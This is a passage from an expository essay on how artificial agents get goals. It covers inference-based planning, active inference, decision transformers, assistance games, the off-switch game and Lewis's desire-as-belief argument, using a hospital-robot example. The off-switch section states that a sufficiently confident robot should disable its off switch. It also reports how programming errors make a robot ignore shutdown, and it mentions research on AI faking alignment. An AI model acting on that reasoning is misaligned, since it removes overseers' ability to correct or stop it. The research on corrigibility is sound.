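Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the rewards must not be positive. The designer can ensure this by subtracting the largest possible reward from all of them. Suppose that, before considering rewards, the agent treats all actions as equally likely. If it now assumes that every step was optimal, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a whole trajectory τ of states and actions:

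$$p(\tau \mid O_{1:T} = 1) \;\propto\; \Big[p(s_1)\prod_{t} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\Big]\exp\Big(\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\Big)$$

The part in brackets is how likely the environment is to produce the trajectory if the agent takes those actions. The exponential makes higher-reward trajectories more probable.

Suppose the robot can reach the laboratory by three routes that always take the same time, and its reward is −1 per minute.

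| Route | Minutes | exp(reward) | Probability, given success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 2 | 0.135 | 0.84 |
| Long corridor | 4 | 0.018 | 0.11 |
| Wait for a porter | 5 | 0.007 | 0.04 |

The robot can choose its route at random with these probabilities. It will usually take the lift but sometimes another route, because this method maximises expected reward plus a bonus for varied choices. Doubling all the rewards raises the probability of taking the lift to 0.98, and larger multiples bring it as close to 1 as the designer likes.

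When a task has many steps, the agent works backwards. For each state and action at the last step, it calculates the probability that the step is optimal. For each earlier step, it multiplies the probability that the step is optimal by the average probability that all later steps will be optimal. The result is a number $\beta_t(s, a)$ for every action in every state. The agent's policy is to choose each action with probability proportional to its number.

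According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this approach lets designers use any advance in approximate inference as a possible planning method. Someone who observes an agent's actions can also use the same model to infer its rewards. But the survey describes planning by this method as inference in the sense of computation, not statistical inference from data. The robot assumes that its plan succeeded without having observed it, and the designer's rewards determine what counts as success. If the robot learns that the lift has become slow, it will infer a different route, but it will still prefer to arrive sooner.

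### Active inference

*Active inference*, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, tries to do without rewards altogether. The agent has a model that predicts what will happen, and a separate *prior preference*, written $P^*$, which gives high probability to the states or observations it should reach. It favours plans with a low *expected free energy*. In the version that Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) use in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, the expected free energy of a plan π at a future step *t* is, in slightly condensed form,

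$$G_t(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q(S_t \mid \pi)\,\|\,P^*(S_t)\big]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q\big[H[P(O_t \mid S_t)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}} - \underbrace{\text{expected information gain}}_{\text{novelty}}$$

*Risk* measures how far the states the agent expects under the plan, $Q(S_t \mid \pi)$, differ from the preferred ones. *Ambiguity* is how uncertain the agent would still be about its observations if it knew its state. Ambiguity is high in a corridor where the robot's location sensor is unreliable. *Novelty* is how much the agent expects to learn about its sensors and the effects of its actions. Novelty lowers the total, so the agent has a reason to explore.

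Suppose the robot's preference gives probability 0.9 to being at the laboratory and 0.1 to being on the ward. A plan that is certain to leave it on the ward has a risk of ln(1/0.1), about 2.3. A plan that is certain to take it to the laboratory has a risk of ln(1/0.9), about 0.1. But a plan that gets it there only nine times in ten has a risk of 0, because it matches the preference exactly. A designer who wants the robot to arrive every time should therefore put almost all of the probability on the laboratory.

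The term "prior preference" makes the goal sound like a belief. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues criticise earlier work for using the same symbol for what an agent prefers to observe and what its model predicts it will observe. They treat the preference as a target outside the model, so the robot can predict that it will be late and still prefer to be on time. They also show that when sensors do not fully reveal the state, a common assumption about the target rules out some preferences over observations. Under this assumption, if the location sensor shows "laboratory" 95% of the time in the laboratory and less often elsewhere, the robot cannot have a target in which the sensor always shows "laboratory".

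An active inference agent infers its plan, but someone has to supply its preferences. Torresan and colleagues acknowledge that these agents generally cannot learn what they should do, and that specifying their preferences amounts to designing a reward function. A designer can convert a reward function into preferences by making each state's preferred probability proportional to the exponential of its reward.

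Some agents learn their preferences from experience. *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* describes one, called Pepper, that learns preferences over states. In a constant environment it formed confident preferences and acted to satisfy them, while in a changing one it remained uncertain and kept exploring. Its designers still chose the rule that turned experience into preferences. A hospital robot with such a rule might come to prefer whatever it was used to, and that may not include delivering samples.

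### Hard goals, soft goals and intermediate goals

Torresan and colleagues tested how the form of the preference affects an agent. They placed agents in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid with no obstacles, with the bottom right corner as the goal. The agents did not know in advance what their moves would do. They could consider 256 plans of four moves each, of which six reached the goal.

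A *hard* goal put nearly all of the preferred probability on one square, while a *soft* goal spread it according to distance from the target. Some agents had only the final goal, and others also had an intermediate goal for every step. Ten agents of each kind played 200 short episodes.

| Preference | Agents that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Hard, with intermediate goals | 100% from episode 8 onwards |
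| Soft, with intermediate goals | Slower to learn, and below 100% in several later episodes |
| Hard, final goal only | At least 60% in most episodes, after a sharp drop around episode 50 |
| Soft, final goal only | Much the same, with slightly more successes overall |

The agents with hard intermediate goals did best but learned less about their surroundings. They found one route and kept to it, whereas the agents with only a final goal discovered all six. Torresan and colleagues suggest that this might make those agents more robust if a route were blocked, though they did not test it. The intermediate goals also specified which route to take, so the agents given them had less to infer.

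The agents with only a final goal also had risk scores that sometimes favoured failing plans, because the agents knew so little about where those plans would lead. Suppose a hard preference gives 0.92 to the goal square and 0.01 to each of the others. If the agent is sure of being in a particular wrong square, the risk for that step is 4.6. If it has no idea which of the nine squares it will be in, the risk is only 1.9. A successful route that it knows well passes through three wrong squares before the goal, for a total risk of 13.9, while a plan that it knows nothing about totals 7.6 over the same four steps. With intermediate goals, each square on the route is the preferred one at that step, so the known route is not penalised in this way.

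The agents still reached the goal in most episodes because they considered all the plans when choosing a move, rather than following only the most probable one. For each possible next move, they added up the probabilities of all the plans in which it came next, and took the move with the highest total.

### When success was luck

Each move on the grid always had the same result. Inferring actions from success becomes dangerous when results also depend on chance. Suppose an agent can choose between an action that always gives a reward of 50 and one that gives 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The second action gives an average reward of only 10.

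To use Levine's basic model, the designer subtracts 100 from every reward. The safe action then has a reward of −50, so it counts as optimal with probability exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²². The gamble has a 0.1 chance of a reward of 0, which always counts as optimal, so the gamble counts as optimal with probability of about 0.1. An agent that assumes it acted optimally therefore concludes that it almost certainly gambled.

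That conclusion follows correctly from the assumption, because an agent that got the best possible result must have gambled and won. But the agent controls only its choice to gamble. It has made the same mistake as the robot in Thomason's logic that wished to ride the lift and concluded that the lift was working. In Levine's correction, the agent may infer its own actions from success but must leave the probabilities of their outcomes unchanged. If *V* is the value of the next state, the correction changes the value of an action from

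$$r(s,a) + \log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp V(s')\big] \qquad \text{to} \qquad r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]$$

With the 100 subtracted, the safe action is worth −50 under both formulas. The gamble is worth about −2.3 under the first and −90 under the second, so the corrected agent takes the safe action.

*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) objects instead that the method wrongly treats the exponential of a reward as the probability that an action is optimal, given what the agent knows. This error can lead an agent to try actions that have no chance of being best, and to perform badly in simple tasks that require it to explore.

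A *decision transformer* learns the connection between actions and success from records of past behaviour. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and trains it to predict the next action from the states and actions so far and the total reward still to come. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how it then acts:

1. The operator sets a target return, such as 100.
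2. The network predicts which action an agent that went on to receive this return would take next, and the agent takes it.
3. The agent subtracts any reward it receives from the target and repeats the process from its new state.

The target return is a stored number that the operator can change without retraining the network. Suppose the records contain 500 safe choices and 500 gambles. About 50 of the gambles returned 100 and none of the safe choices did, so if the operator sets the target to 100, the agent always gambles and receives an average return of 10. More data would not help, because the network already predicts the records correctly.

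In this case the operator could ask for 50 instead, but would have to know that 50 was the best average available. A target that is too low may also lead the agent to imitate mediocre behaviour. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that even the right target can fail. In its gambling task, a safe action always pays 1, and one of two gambles sometimes pays 1 but loses money on average. A third of the past episodes that returned 1 were gambles, so an agent that aims for 1 gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17.

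Paster and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way can reliably achieve a target only if knowing that a past episode achieved it gives no information about how chance turned out. Their correction, ESPER, sorts the recorded episodes into groups. One network assigns the groups, and a second is trained to predict from them how the environment will respond. The first learns to form groups that don't help with this prediction but are still informative about which actions the agent took. ESPER then labels each episode with its group's average return instead of its own. All the gambles in the first example would get the label 10 and all the safe choices 50, so an agent that aimed for 50 would make the safe choice.

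They compared ESPER with the ordinary method and with CQL, which estimates the value of each action. The best possible average score in each task was 1.

| Task | Ordinary target return | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, against an opponent that plays partly at random | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang and Schuurmans (2022) likewise separate what an agent's actions determine from what chance determines. They prove that asking their agent for a high return produces high-return behaviour, and the agent did much better than a decision transformer in highly random environments.

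### Goal-models

In *On Goal-Models* (2026), the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes a different way to describe goals. A goal-model is the same kind of thing as a world-model, but represents how an agent wants the world to be instead of how it thinks the world is. As in active inference, one can then talk about the distance between a belief and a goal, and about moving towards the goal.

Ngo describes utility functions as "global but shallow" and goal-models as "local but deep". A utility function scores every possible state of the world, usually based on a few simple features. An architect's goal-model of a great cathedral is a detailed idea of how its parts should fit together. She might be unable to score every other cathedral, or to say what chance of getting one would justify giving up another. She can still work towards her ideal, as a guided rocket corrects its course without calculating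 how bad each possible miss would be.

A goal-model works best when the agent is already close to its goal. Ngo contrasts a chief executive who keeps a company on course with a high school student who wants to become one. The student is so far from her goal that she first has to choose between plans by how likely they are to succeed. In such cases, a goal-model also provides little help in choosing between a certain reward of 50 and a one-in-ten chance of 100. Ngo thinks that an architect with a vision should not be asking such questions, but a hospital robot choosing between an unreliable lift and a slow corridor cannot avoid them.

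He calls the idea "fairly inchoate" because he does not know what a world-model is. He is not satisfied with defining one as something that generates predictions. He compares this to defining a parliament as something that generates laws, which leaves out how its members reach agreement. He suspects that a world-model consists of many partial models that sometimes disagree, but he cannot explain how they produce a single prediction. He also says he has not read far into the work on active inference, which may have a better answer.

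Ngo suggests that people choose their goals and plans to fit their identities, such as "I'm a good person". A commenter asked where these identities come from. One reply was that people adopt new identities that fit their earlier ones, starting with whatever their brain chemistry has rewarded.

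## Whether evidence alone can give an agent a goal

Each design so far starts with something a person supplied, whether a desire rule, a reward, the desired state in NARS or the prior preference in active inference. Some newer agents start with much less, because their designers leave the goal open and the agent infers what a person wants from their behaviour. Philosophers have asked whether even an agent's most basic motivation could come from a belief.

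### Learning what a nurse wants

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) defines what researchers now call an *assistance game*. A person and a robot act in the same environment and both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each reward function the person might have, and treats her actions as evidence.

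Suppose a nurse hands the hospital robot a sample. The robot considers two hypotheses: that she cares most about speed (probability 0.7), or that she cares most about gentle handling (0.3). The lift is fast but jolts its load, while the long corridor is slow and smooth. The nurse then packs the sample in a padded box. The robot estimates that she would do this with probability 0.8 if she wanted gentle handling, but only 0.2 if she wanted speed. By Bayes' rule,

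$$P(\text{gentle} \mid \text{box}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.63$$

| Route | Value if she wants speed | Value if she wants gentle handling | Expected value before the box | Expected value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 10 | 2 | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| Long corridor | 4 | 10 | 5.8 | 7.8 |

The robot switches to the corridor, although nobody told it to be gentle and it has no rule linking padded boxes to corridors. It has derived the goal of a smooth journey from evidence about the nurse. But this conclusion depends on the two likelihoods, 0.8 and 0.2. If the nurse packs every sample in a padded box, the box is no evidence that the nurse wants a smooth journey, and a robot that assumed otherwise would take the slow route for no reason.

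### How to interpret a person's actions

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a person can teach a robot her preferences poorly by acting as she would if she were alone, which is the simplest assumption about her behavior. In their example, she makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose she values a staple at 0.52 and a paperclip at 0.48. Working alone, she would make two staples. A robot with no prior knowledge of her preference would conclude that she probably likes staples much better and make 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.04 less to her, but the robot concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

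A robot that ignores this kind of teaching can be impossible to correct. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) consider a person and a robot building a shape from blocks. Two blocks are in place, and each will add one more. One possible shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

Suppose the person wants the first shape, with both blocks at the side, but the robot gives it a probability of only 0.2. She puts her block at the side. She would certainly do this if she wanted the first shape, and half the time if she wanted the second, so the robot's probability for the first shape rises only to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or one third. The robot still favours the second shape and puts its block on top. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have been certain she wanted the second shape. So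 neither move gets her the shape she wants, and the same is true whenever the robot's initial probability for the first shape is below one third.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution is a *pragmatic* robot, which assumes that the person chooses her moves with its response in mind. Someone who wanted the second shape would put her block on top, because that is the clearest signal, so the robot infers from a block at the side that she wants the first shape. If it assumes that she chooses perfectly, its probability for the first shape goes to 1, whatever it was before. The person can then always get the shape she wants in this game.

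The pragmatic robot can also misread a person who is not thinking about the robot. If she wants the second shape, she will put her block at the side half the time, and the robot will then confidently build the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that pragmatic robots still give people more control, because these robots respond more strongly to what people do. They tested this only in calculations on the block game, without human partners.

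People also make plans that fail. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes someone who wants a blue gem behind locked doors. She uses her only key to get closer to it, without noticing that she needed to collect two more keys first. An observer who assumed perfect planning would conclude that she wanted something else. The paper's program instead models people as searching a limited number of steps ahead, carrying out a partial plan and then planning again. Even when she will never reach the gem, and so most needs help, the program can infer that she wants it.

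In all these examples the robot has a short list of possible goals. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) address cases where the list is too long to check. Their program guesses goals from the steps a person has already completed, then discards guesses that would make her actions irrational. They tested it on a game in which people watch someone stack lettered blocks and guess the word. If the stack reads "ink" and a "p" is available, "pink" is a natural guess. If the player then puts a "t" on top of the "p", "pink" becomes unlikely, because she would have to move the "t" to use the "p". The program's guesses were slightly closer to those of 100 participants than were the guesses of a program that checked every possible word, and it needed much less computation. Such an agent can infer a goal that no designer listed, if it can build the goal from parts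 it knows.

### Treating instructions as evidence

A person may also write down what she wants and leave something out. In Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), *Inverse Reward Design*, an engineer called Alice writes a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. She never thinks about lava, so her reward function gives it no sensible value. A robot that maximises the function as written may drive straight in. The alternative is to treat the function as evidence about the true reward, and to remember which environment Alice had in mind when she wrote it. If $\tilde w$ stands for the weights she wrote down and $w^*$ for the ones that express what she really wants, the robot assumes that

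$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \text{training environment}) \propto \exp\big(\beta \cdot \text{expected true reward of the behaviour that } \tilde w \text{ produces there}\big)$$

where β measures how good Alice is at writing reward functions. The training environment had no lava, so a true reward that heavily penalises lava would explain her function just as well as one that ignores it. The robot therefore knows what she wants on grass and dirt but not on lava.

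The robot also has to act on that uncertainty. If it maximised the average reward over the possibilities, high and low values for lava could cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had it prepare for the worst reward function it considered plausible, and in their simulations it entered lava much less often than a robot that took Alice's function literally. This worked even when the robot had no category for lava and saw only unfamiliar sensor readings, though less well if software had first sorted every reading into grass, dirt or target. The method makes the robot cautious about everything new, so it would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The robot can recover the true reward only if the reward functions it considers include one close to the true one.

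Instructions can also leave out things that seem too obvious to mention. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum without knowing that the city has a metro. She assumes that any route will cross the river and pass through the centre. She may want to see both, but has no reason to ask for what she thinks is unavoidable. The agent knows about the metro and could send her underground, where she would see neither.

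Their method looks for *bottlenecks*, which are states that every route to the goal passes through. It proceeds as follows:

1. The agent lists the different ways the person might think the world works.
2. It finds the bottlenecks in each of these models and treats all of them as possible unstated subgoals.
3. If one plan can achieve them all, it adopts that plan without asking anything.
4. Otherwise it asks about one possible subgoal at a time, choosing questions so as to need as few as possible, until it has a plan that is sure to satisfy her or knows that none exists.

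On small simulated grids, the agent needed 2.0 to 3.3 questions on average, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 for one that asked about every bottleneck. On larger grids the saving was usually bigger, with about 3 questions instead of 12. Tulli and colleagues have not yet tried the method with people, who may answer less reliably than the simulated users. The method also finds only wishes that a person left out because they believed any plan would fulfil them. If a nurse doesn't ask for a sample to be logged because she believes every route to the laboratory passes the reception desk where staff log samples, the robot can discover that she wants it logged. But it will not discover that the sample must stay upright if she forgot to mention it.

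### Why an uncertain robot lets itself be switched off

An agent that is unsure of its goal has a reason to accept correction. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that is considering an action worth an unknown amount *U* to a person. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait, in which case she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. If she always chooses correctly, the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

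$$\Delta = \min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\ \ \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\big\}$$

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot benefits from waiting because it learns something from her decision.

Suppose the hospital robot is considering a short cut through a ward during rest hour. The short cut is worth 10 to the nurse if she does not mind the noise and −20 if she does. The last column below is for a nurse who makes the wrong choice 5% of the time.

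| Robot's credence that she does not mind | Go without asking | Ask a nurse who never errs | Ask a nurse who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 1.00 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.5 |

As the robot becomes more certain, it gains less from asking. The gain shrinks to zero if the nurse is perfect, but becomes a loss if the nurse is fallible, in which case a robot with a credence of 0.99 should go ahead without asking, and disable its off switch if it has to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with no uncertainty should defer only to a perfectly rational person. They think this is sometimes right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

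*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a game in which the person first sends the robot a signal about her preferences. If she is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only when it is uncertain about what she wants. But uncertainty is not always enough to make an AI defer. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the person and the AI each know things that the other does not, and the AI sometimes defers less when the person is better informed.

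The robot's certainty may also be mistaken. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that programming errors in the set of possible reward functions can remove the incentive to follow a shutdown command. Suppose the hospital robot's programmer forgot that patients need sleep, so the short cut is good under every reward function the robot considers. When the nurse reaches for the switch, the robot can only interpret this as her mistake. Carey prefers safeguards that rely on one small, well-checked part of the program, because it is hard to be sure that an entire set of hypotheses is right.

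### What these robots did not infer

A robot in an assistance game infers what a person wants, but it does not infer that it should help. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that if a robot simply learned a person's reward function and adopted it, a robot that watched people in the morning would learn to want coffee for itself. They therefore give the robot "the fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human". Evidence determines what that objective requires on a given day but does not change the objective.

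A robot with the opposite goal could use the same evidence. A saboteur's robot could watch the nurse pack the padded box, reach the same probability of 0.63 that she wants gentle handling, and choose the lift in order to damage the sample. The two robots would agree about every fact, including what she wants.

The designer also has to decide whom the robot serves. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) studies robots that act for several people with different preferences and try to maximise the sum of their rewards. This gives people a reason to mislead the robot. A nurse who knows that it averages her wishes with a doctor's may exaggerate hers. The decision to add up everyone's rewards rather than, say, put patients first is another premise that the robot does not get from watching people.

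This fits the *Humean theory of motivation*, according to which nobody acts on a belief without also having a desire. An agent acts on a belief about the nurse's wishes only if it wants to satisfy or frustrate them. But perhaps beliefs about what is good, or what should be the case, are different. McCarthy thought one could ascribe to a thermostat a belief about what the temperature *should* be. If the robot believed that helping the nurse would be *good*, some philosophers would say that it needed no further desire.

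### Desire as belief

In 1988 the philosopher David Lewis, who sided with Hume, gave this idea a precise form in order to refute it. Let *C* be an agent's credences and *V* a measure, from 0 to 1, of how much it desires things. For any statement *A*, let Å (pronounced "A-halo") be the statement that *A* is good. The *desire-as-belief thesis* is that for every rational agent

$$V(A) = C(Å)$$

If the robot has credence 0.5 that it would be good for the sample to reach the laboratory, it desires that outcome to degree 0.5. It could then get its desires from evidence, as it does its other beliefs.

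Lewis published a simpler argument against the thesis in 1996. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, set it out in roughly these steps:

1. The thesis applies to all rational agents at all times, so it must still hold after an agent has learned something new.
2. Learning that *A* is true does not change how desirable *A* is. Bradley and Stefánsson call this assumption *Invariance*.
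3. Before the agent learns *A*, its desire for *A* equals *C*(Å). Afterwards it equals *C*(Å | *A*), the credence in Å given *A*. By step 2 the desire has not changed, so *C*(Å) = *C*(Å | *A*). In other words, *A* and Å are independent.
4. By step 1, they must remain independent whatever the agent learns.
5. But if the agent learns only that at least one of *A* and Å is true, they stop being independent.

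As a numerical example of the last step, let *A* be "the sample is at the laboratory". The robot has credence 0.5 in *A* and 0.5 in Å, and the two are independent. A light on its control panel then comes on. The robot knows that the light comes on if the sample has arrived, if its arrival would be good, or both.

| Case | Credence before the light | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| At the laboratory, and this is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
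| At the laboratory, and this is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not at the laboratory, but this would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not at the laboratory, and this would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

The robot's credence that it is good for the sample to be at the laboratory is now 2/3, the sum of the first and third rows. But its credence *given* that the sample is there is still 1/2, because the light ruled out only a case in which the sample was somewhere else. According to the thesis, the robot should now desire delivery to degree 2/3. If it then learned that the sample had arrived, its desire should be 1/2 according to the thesis, but by step 2 that news should not change its desire.

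Hájek and Pettit (2004) note in *Desire Beyond Belief* that the argument still works if desire and belief need only be nearly equal, or proportional to each other, because the gap between the two credences can be large.

### Ways to save the connection

As Hájek and Pettit explain, Lewis splits the thesis into two parts. One part is that *A* and Å are independent, and this is what fails when the light comes on. The other part is

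$$V(A) = C(Å \mid A)$$

On this version, the robot's desire depends on how likely delivery is to be good *if it happens*. In the example, that probability is 1/2 both before and after the light comes on, so the contradiction disappears. There are other reasons to prefer this version. Suppose the laboratory turns away samples that nobody needs. The robot may then be only half sure that delivery would be good, but it can be certain that any sample the laboratory has accepted was worth delivering, so it is reasonable for the robot to want its sample to be accepted.

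A different problem affects both versions. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine a sailor whose two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. The sailor is almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and equally certain about Bob. Saving both is about twice as desirable as saving one. If the sailor's credence that saving Ann would be good is 0.95, the credence that saving both would be good would have to be about 1.9, but credences cannot exceed 1. A degree of belief measures how sure someone is that a thing is good, not how good it is. This objection does not depend on Lewis's argument, and it seems decisive against any version on which things are simply good or not good.

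The natural remedy is to let goodness come in degrees. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes that a rational person desires things to the extent of their *expected* goodness. One way to write this is

$$V(A) = \sum_i i \cdot C(A \text{ is good to degree } i \mid A)$$

Saving both friends can then have about twice the expected goodness of saving one. Broome argues that this thesis is consistent with decision theory, and that Humeans and their opponents should both accept it. Lewis thought a thesis of this kind was coherent but the wrong form of anti-Humeanism. The matter is still open, because *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis* (Nissan-Rozen, 2015) proves that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable-looking conditions can hold together only in trivial cases.

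Bradley and Stefánsson also reject step 2 of Lewis's argument. Lewis was using a version of decision theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which the desirability of a statement is usually taken to measure how welcome the news of its truth would be. Someone who is almost certain to survive the day will not be very excited to learn that she will. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of anything approaches a fixed neutral level as the agent becomes certain of it:

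$$V(\text{neutral}) = V(A)\,C(A) + V(\neg A)\,C(\neg A)$$

When *C*(*A*) reaches 1, the second term vanishes and *V*(*A*) equals the neutral value. Learning *A* therefore normally changes how desirable *A* is, so Lewis's argument relies on an assumption that contradicts his own decision theory. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, also thinks the argument is unsound, and claims to disprove one of its essential assumptions from principles Lewis accepted.

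Lewis defended step 2 by arguing that a complete description of a possible situation includes what is good in that situation, so no later change of opinion can affect the situation's value. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that such a description would have to include a statement about its own goodness, and that we need not allow such statements. Bradley and the philosopher Christian List published a framework in 2009 that leaves them out. Each possibility in it is a pair consisting of a factual world and an evaluative world. The evaluative world settles whether it is good that the sample arrives, but not whether it is good that this is good. One can state the desire-as-belief thesis in this framework without being committed to Invariance.

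If we give up Invariance and let the robot's desire for delivery fall to neutral when it learns that the sample has arrived, the thesis implies that its credence that delivery is good must change too, even though learning that a delivery has happened is no reason to doubt that it was good. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that the agent's ranking of possible worlds stays the same and only the numbers change, because they measure goodness relative to what the agent expected. On their account, the meaning of "*A* is good" changes with the agent's expectations.

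Hájek and Pettit reply using the same kind of shift. Lewis assumes that Å is the same statement for all agents. But on some theories of ethics, what "good" means depends on the speaker's state of mind, much as what "here" or "I" means depends on where the speaker is or who is speaking. If "*A* is good" means "I approve of *A*", then the robot's change of mind when the light comes on may also change which statement Å is, and its credence in the new statement can still match its desire. Lewis anticipated this reply and called it too easy, since almost any degree of desire matches the credence in *some* statement. Hájek and Pettit respond that established theories of ethics specify which statement Å is, so the match need not be arbitrary.

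The reply saves the equation, but it gives an agent no new source of goals if "good" means "what I approve of". A robot that believes in this sense that delivery is good has only noticed a motivation it already had. Hájek and Pettit avoid this problem in another version, where the *right* action is the one that produces the most goodness according to the agent's own probabilities, and goodness itself does not depend on the agent. The robot's beliefs about what is right could then go beyond its existing desires, but it would need some way to find out what is good.

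Other philosophers have tried changing the decision theory. In 1997 Alex Byrne and Hájek suggested that Lewis's argument fails if we measure desire with *causal* decision theory, which considers only what an action would bring about and ignores what it would be evidence for. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, concludes that there is "no shortcut through causalization". He shows that, on certain assumptions, the argument also works with causal decision theory. It cannot be stated in one version of that theory, but he rejects that version for other reasons.

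### What the theorem leaves open

Even if Lewis's argument is sound, it refutes only the view that an agent's desire for something equals, nearly equals or is proportional to its credence that the thing is good. An anti-Humean could still hold that believing something is good tends to produce some desire for it, even if no such formula relates the two.

The desire-as-belief thesis, if true, would also not refute the Humean theory, which is about what moves an agent to act. A formula relating two numbers does not settle that. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that the thesis describes *rational* agents. Michael Smith, a prominent defender of the Humean theory, allows that rationality may require people with certain beliefs to have certain desires as well. The belief and the desire would still be different states, and an irrational person could have one without the other.

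An artificial agent's program shows what determines its actions. Suppose two robots both have credence 0.9 that it would be good for the sample to arrive. The first robot's program selects the action with the highest expected goodness. The second robot's program selects the action that uses the least battery, and consults the robot's beliefs about goodness only when someone asks for its opinion. The first robot delivers the sample and the second stays on its charger, although they have the same beliefs.

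A Humean would say that the first robot has a desire to do what is good, and that its designer built this desire into the selection rule. An anti-Humean could answer that the rule is not a desire, just as a rule for drawing conclusions from premises is not a further premise. She could also say that the second robot does not really believe that delivery is good, because part of believing this is being moved by it. If both descriptions fit the same program, the dispute is partly about what to call the selection rule. Either way, a designer had to write that rule or train the robot to follow it, and no evidence about samples or nurses would have made the second robot start delivering.

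Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong compares it to Hume's view that reason and morality are independent, but notes that, according to Bostrom, the thesis does not depend on the Humean theory of motivation. The two robots show why. Even if a true belief about goodness would move any agent that had it, engineers might build a very capable agent that had no such beliefs. Armstrong defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal *can exist*, except for goals that are too complex to use or that refer to the agent's own intelligence. This is easy to show for an agent with a separate utility function, because one can replace the function without changing the planning.

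A robot that acted on beliefs about goodness would also need to know what counts as evidence for them. The padded box was evidence about the nurse's wishes because the robot had estimates of how she would behave under each hypothesis. To learn whether delivery is good, it would need similar estimates of what it would observe if delivery were good and if it were not. The designer could treat people's approval, patients' recovery, or the absence of pain as evidence of goodness, and robots built on these different assumptions could draw different conclusions from the same observations.

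The choice also affects how the robot treats its off switch. A robot that serves the nurse's wishes asks her because she knows what they are. A robot that serves the good would ask her only if it considered her a reliable judge of what is good, and it might come to consider itself the better judge.

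## Looking for goals inside trained neural networks

An engineer can usually find out why one of these robots delivers samples by reading the rule that selects its actions. Training a neural network instead produces millions or billions of unlabelled numbers. To find out whether the network has a goal, researchers put it in new situations and watch what it does, or examine its internal computations and try changing them.

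Finding information about a goal in a trained network is easier than finding a goal. A robot's network might represent where the laboratory is without using that information to choose the robot's actions. If the network does use the information, editing it will change where the robot goes. But being used this way doesn't make the information a stored goal like those in Jadex, which last while the agent does other things and which an engineer can change independently.

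### Is there a goal slot?

AI researchers disagree about whether training would ever produce anything like a stored goal. In a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a possibility he calls *clean* goal-directedness, in which a *goal slot* is attached to a *goal-pursuing engine*. The engine consists of the system's knowledge, planning ability and other skills, and the slot determines what they are used for. If the hospital robot had this structure, replacing "laboratory" with "pharmacy" in the slot would send it to the pharmacy with its skills intact.

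In a *messy* system, goals, beliefs and skills are mixed together in habits and impulses, and different situations set off different parts of the mix. Carlsmith's example is two equally able people who apply for a job on a factory farm. Fred loves the work, while Bob cares about animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities. Bob will probably do the job worse however hard he tries, because his compassion gets in the way. If AI systems are like this, changing their goals may also change their abilities. Training might also have to alter much of the network to give it a new goal, whereas in a clean system a small adjustment to the slot could be enough.

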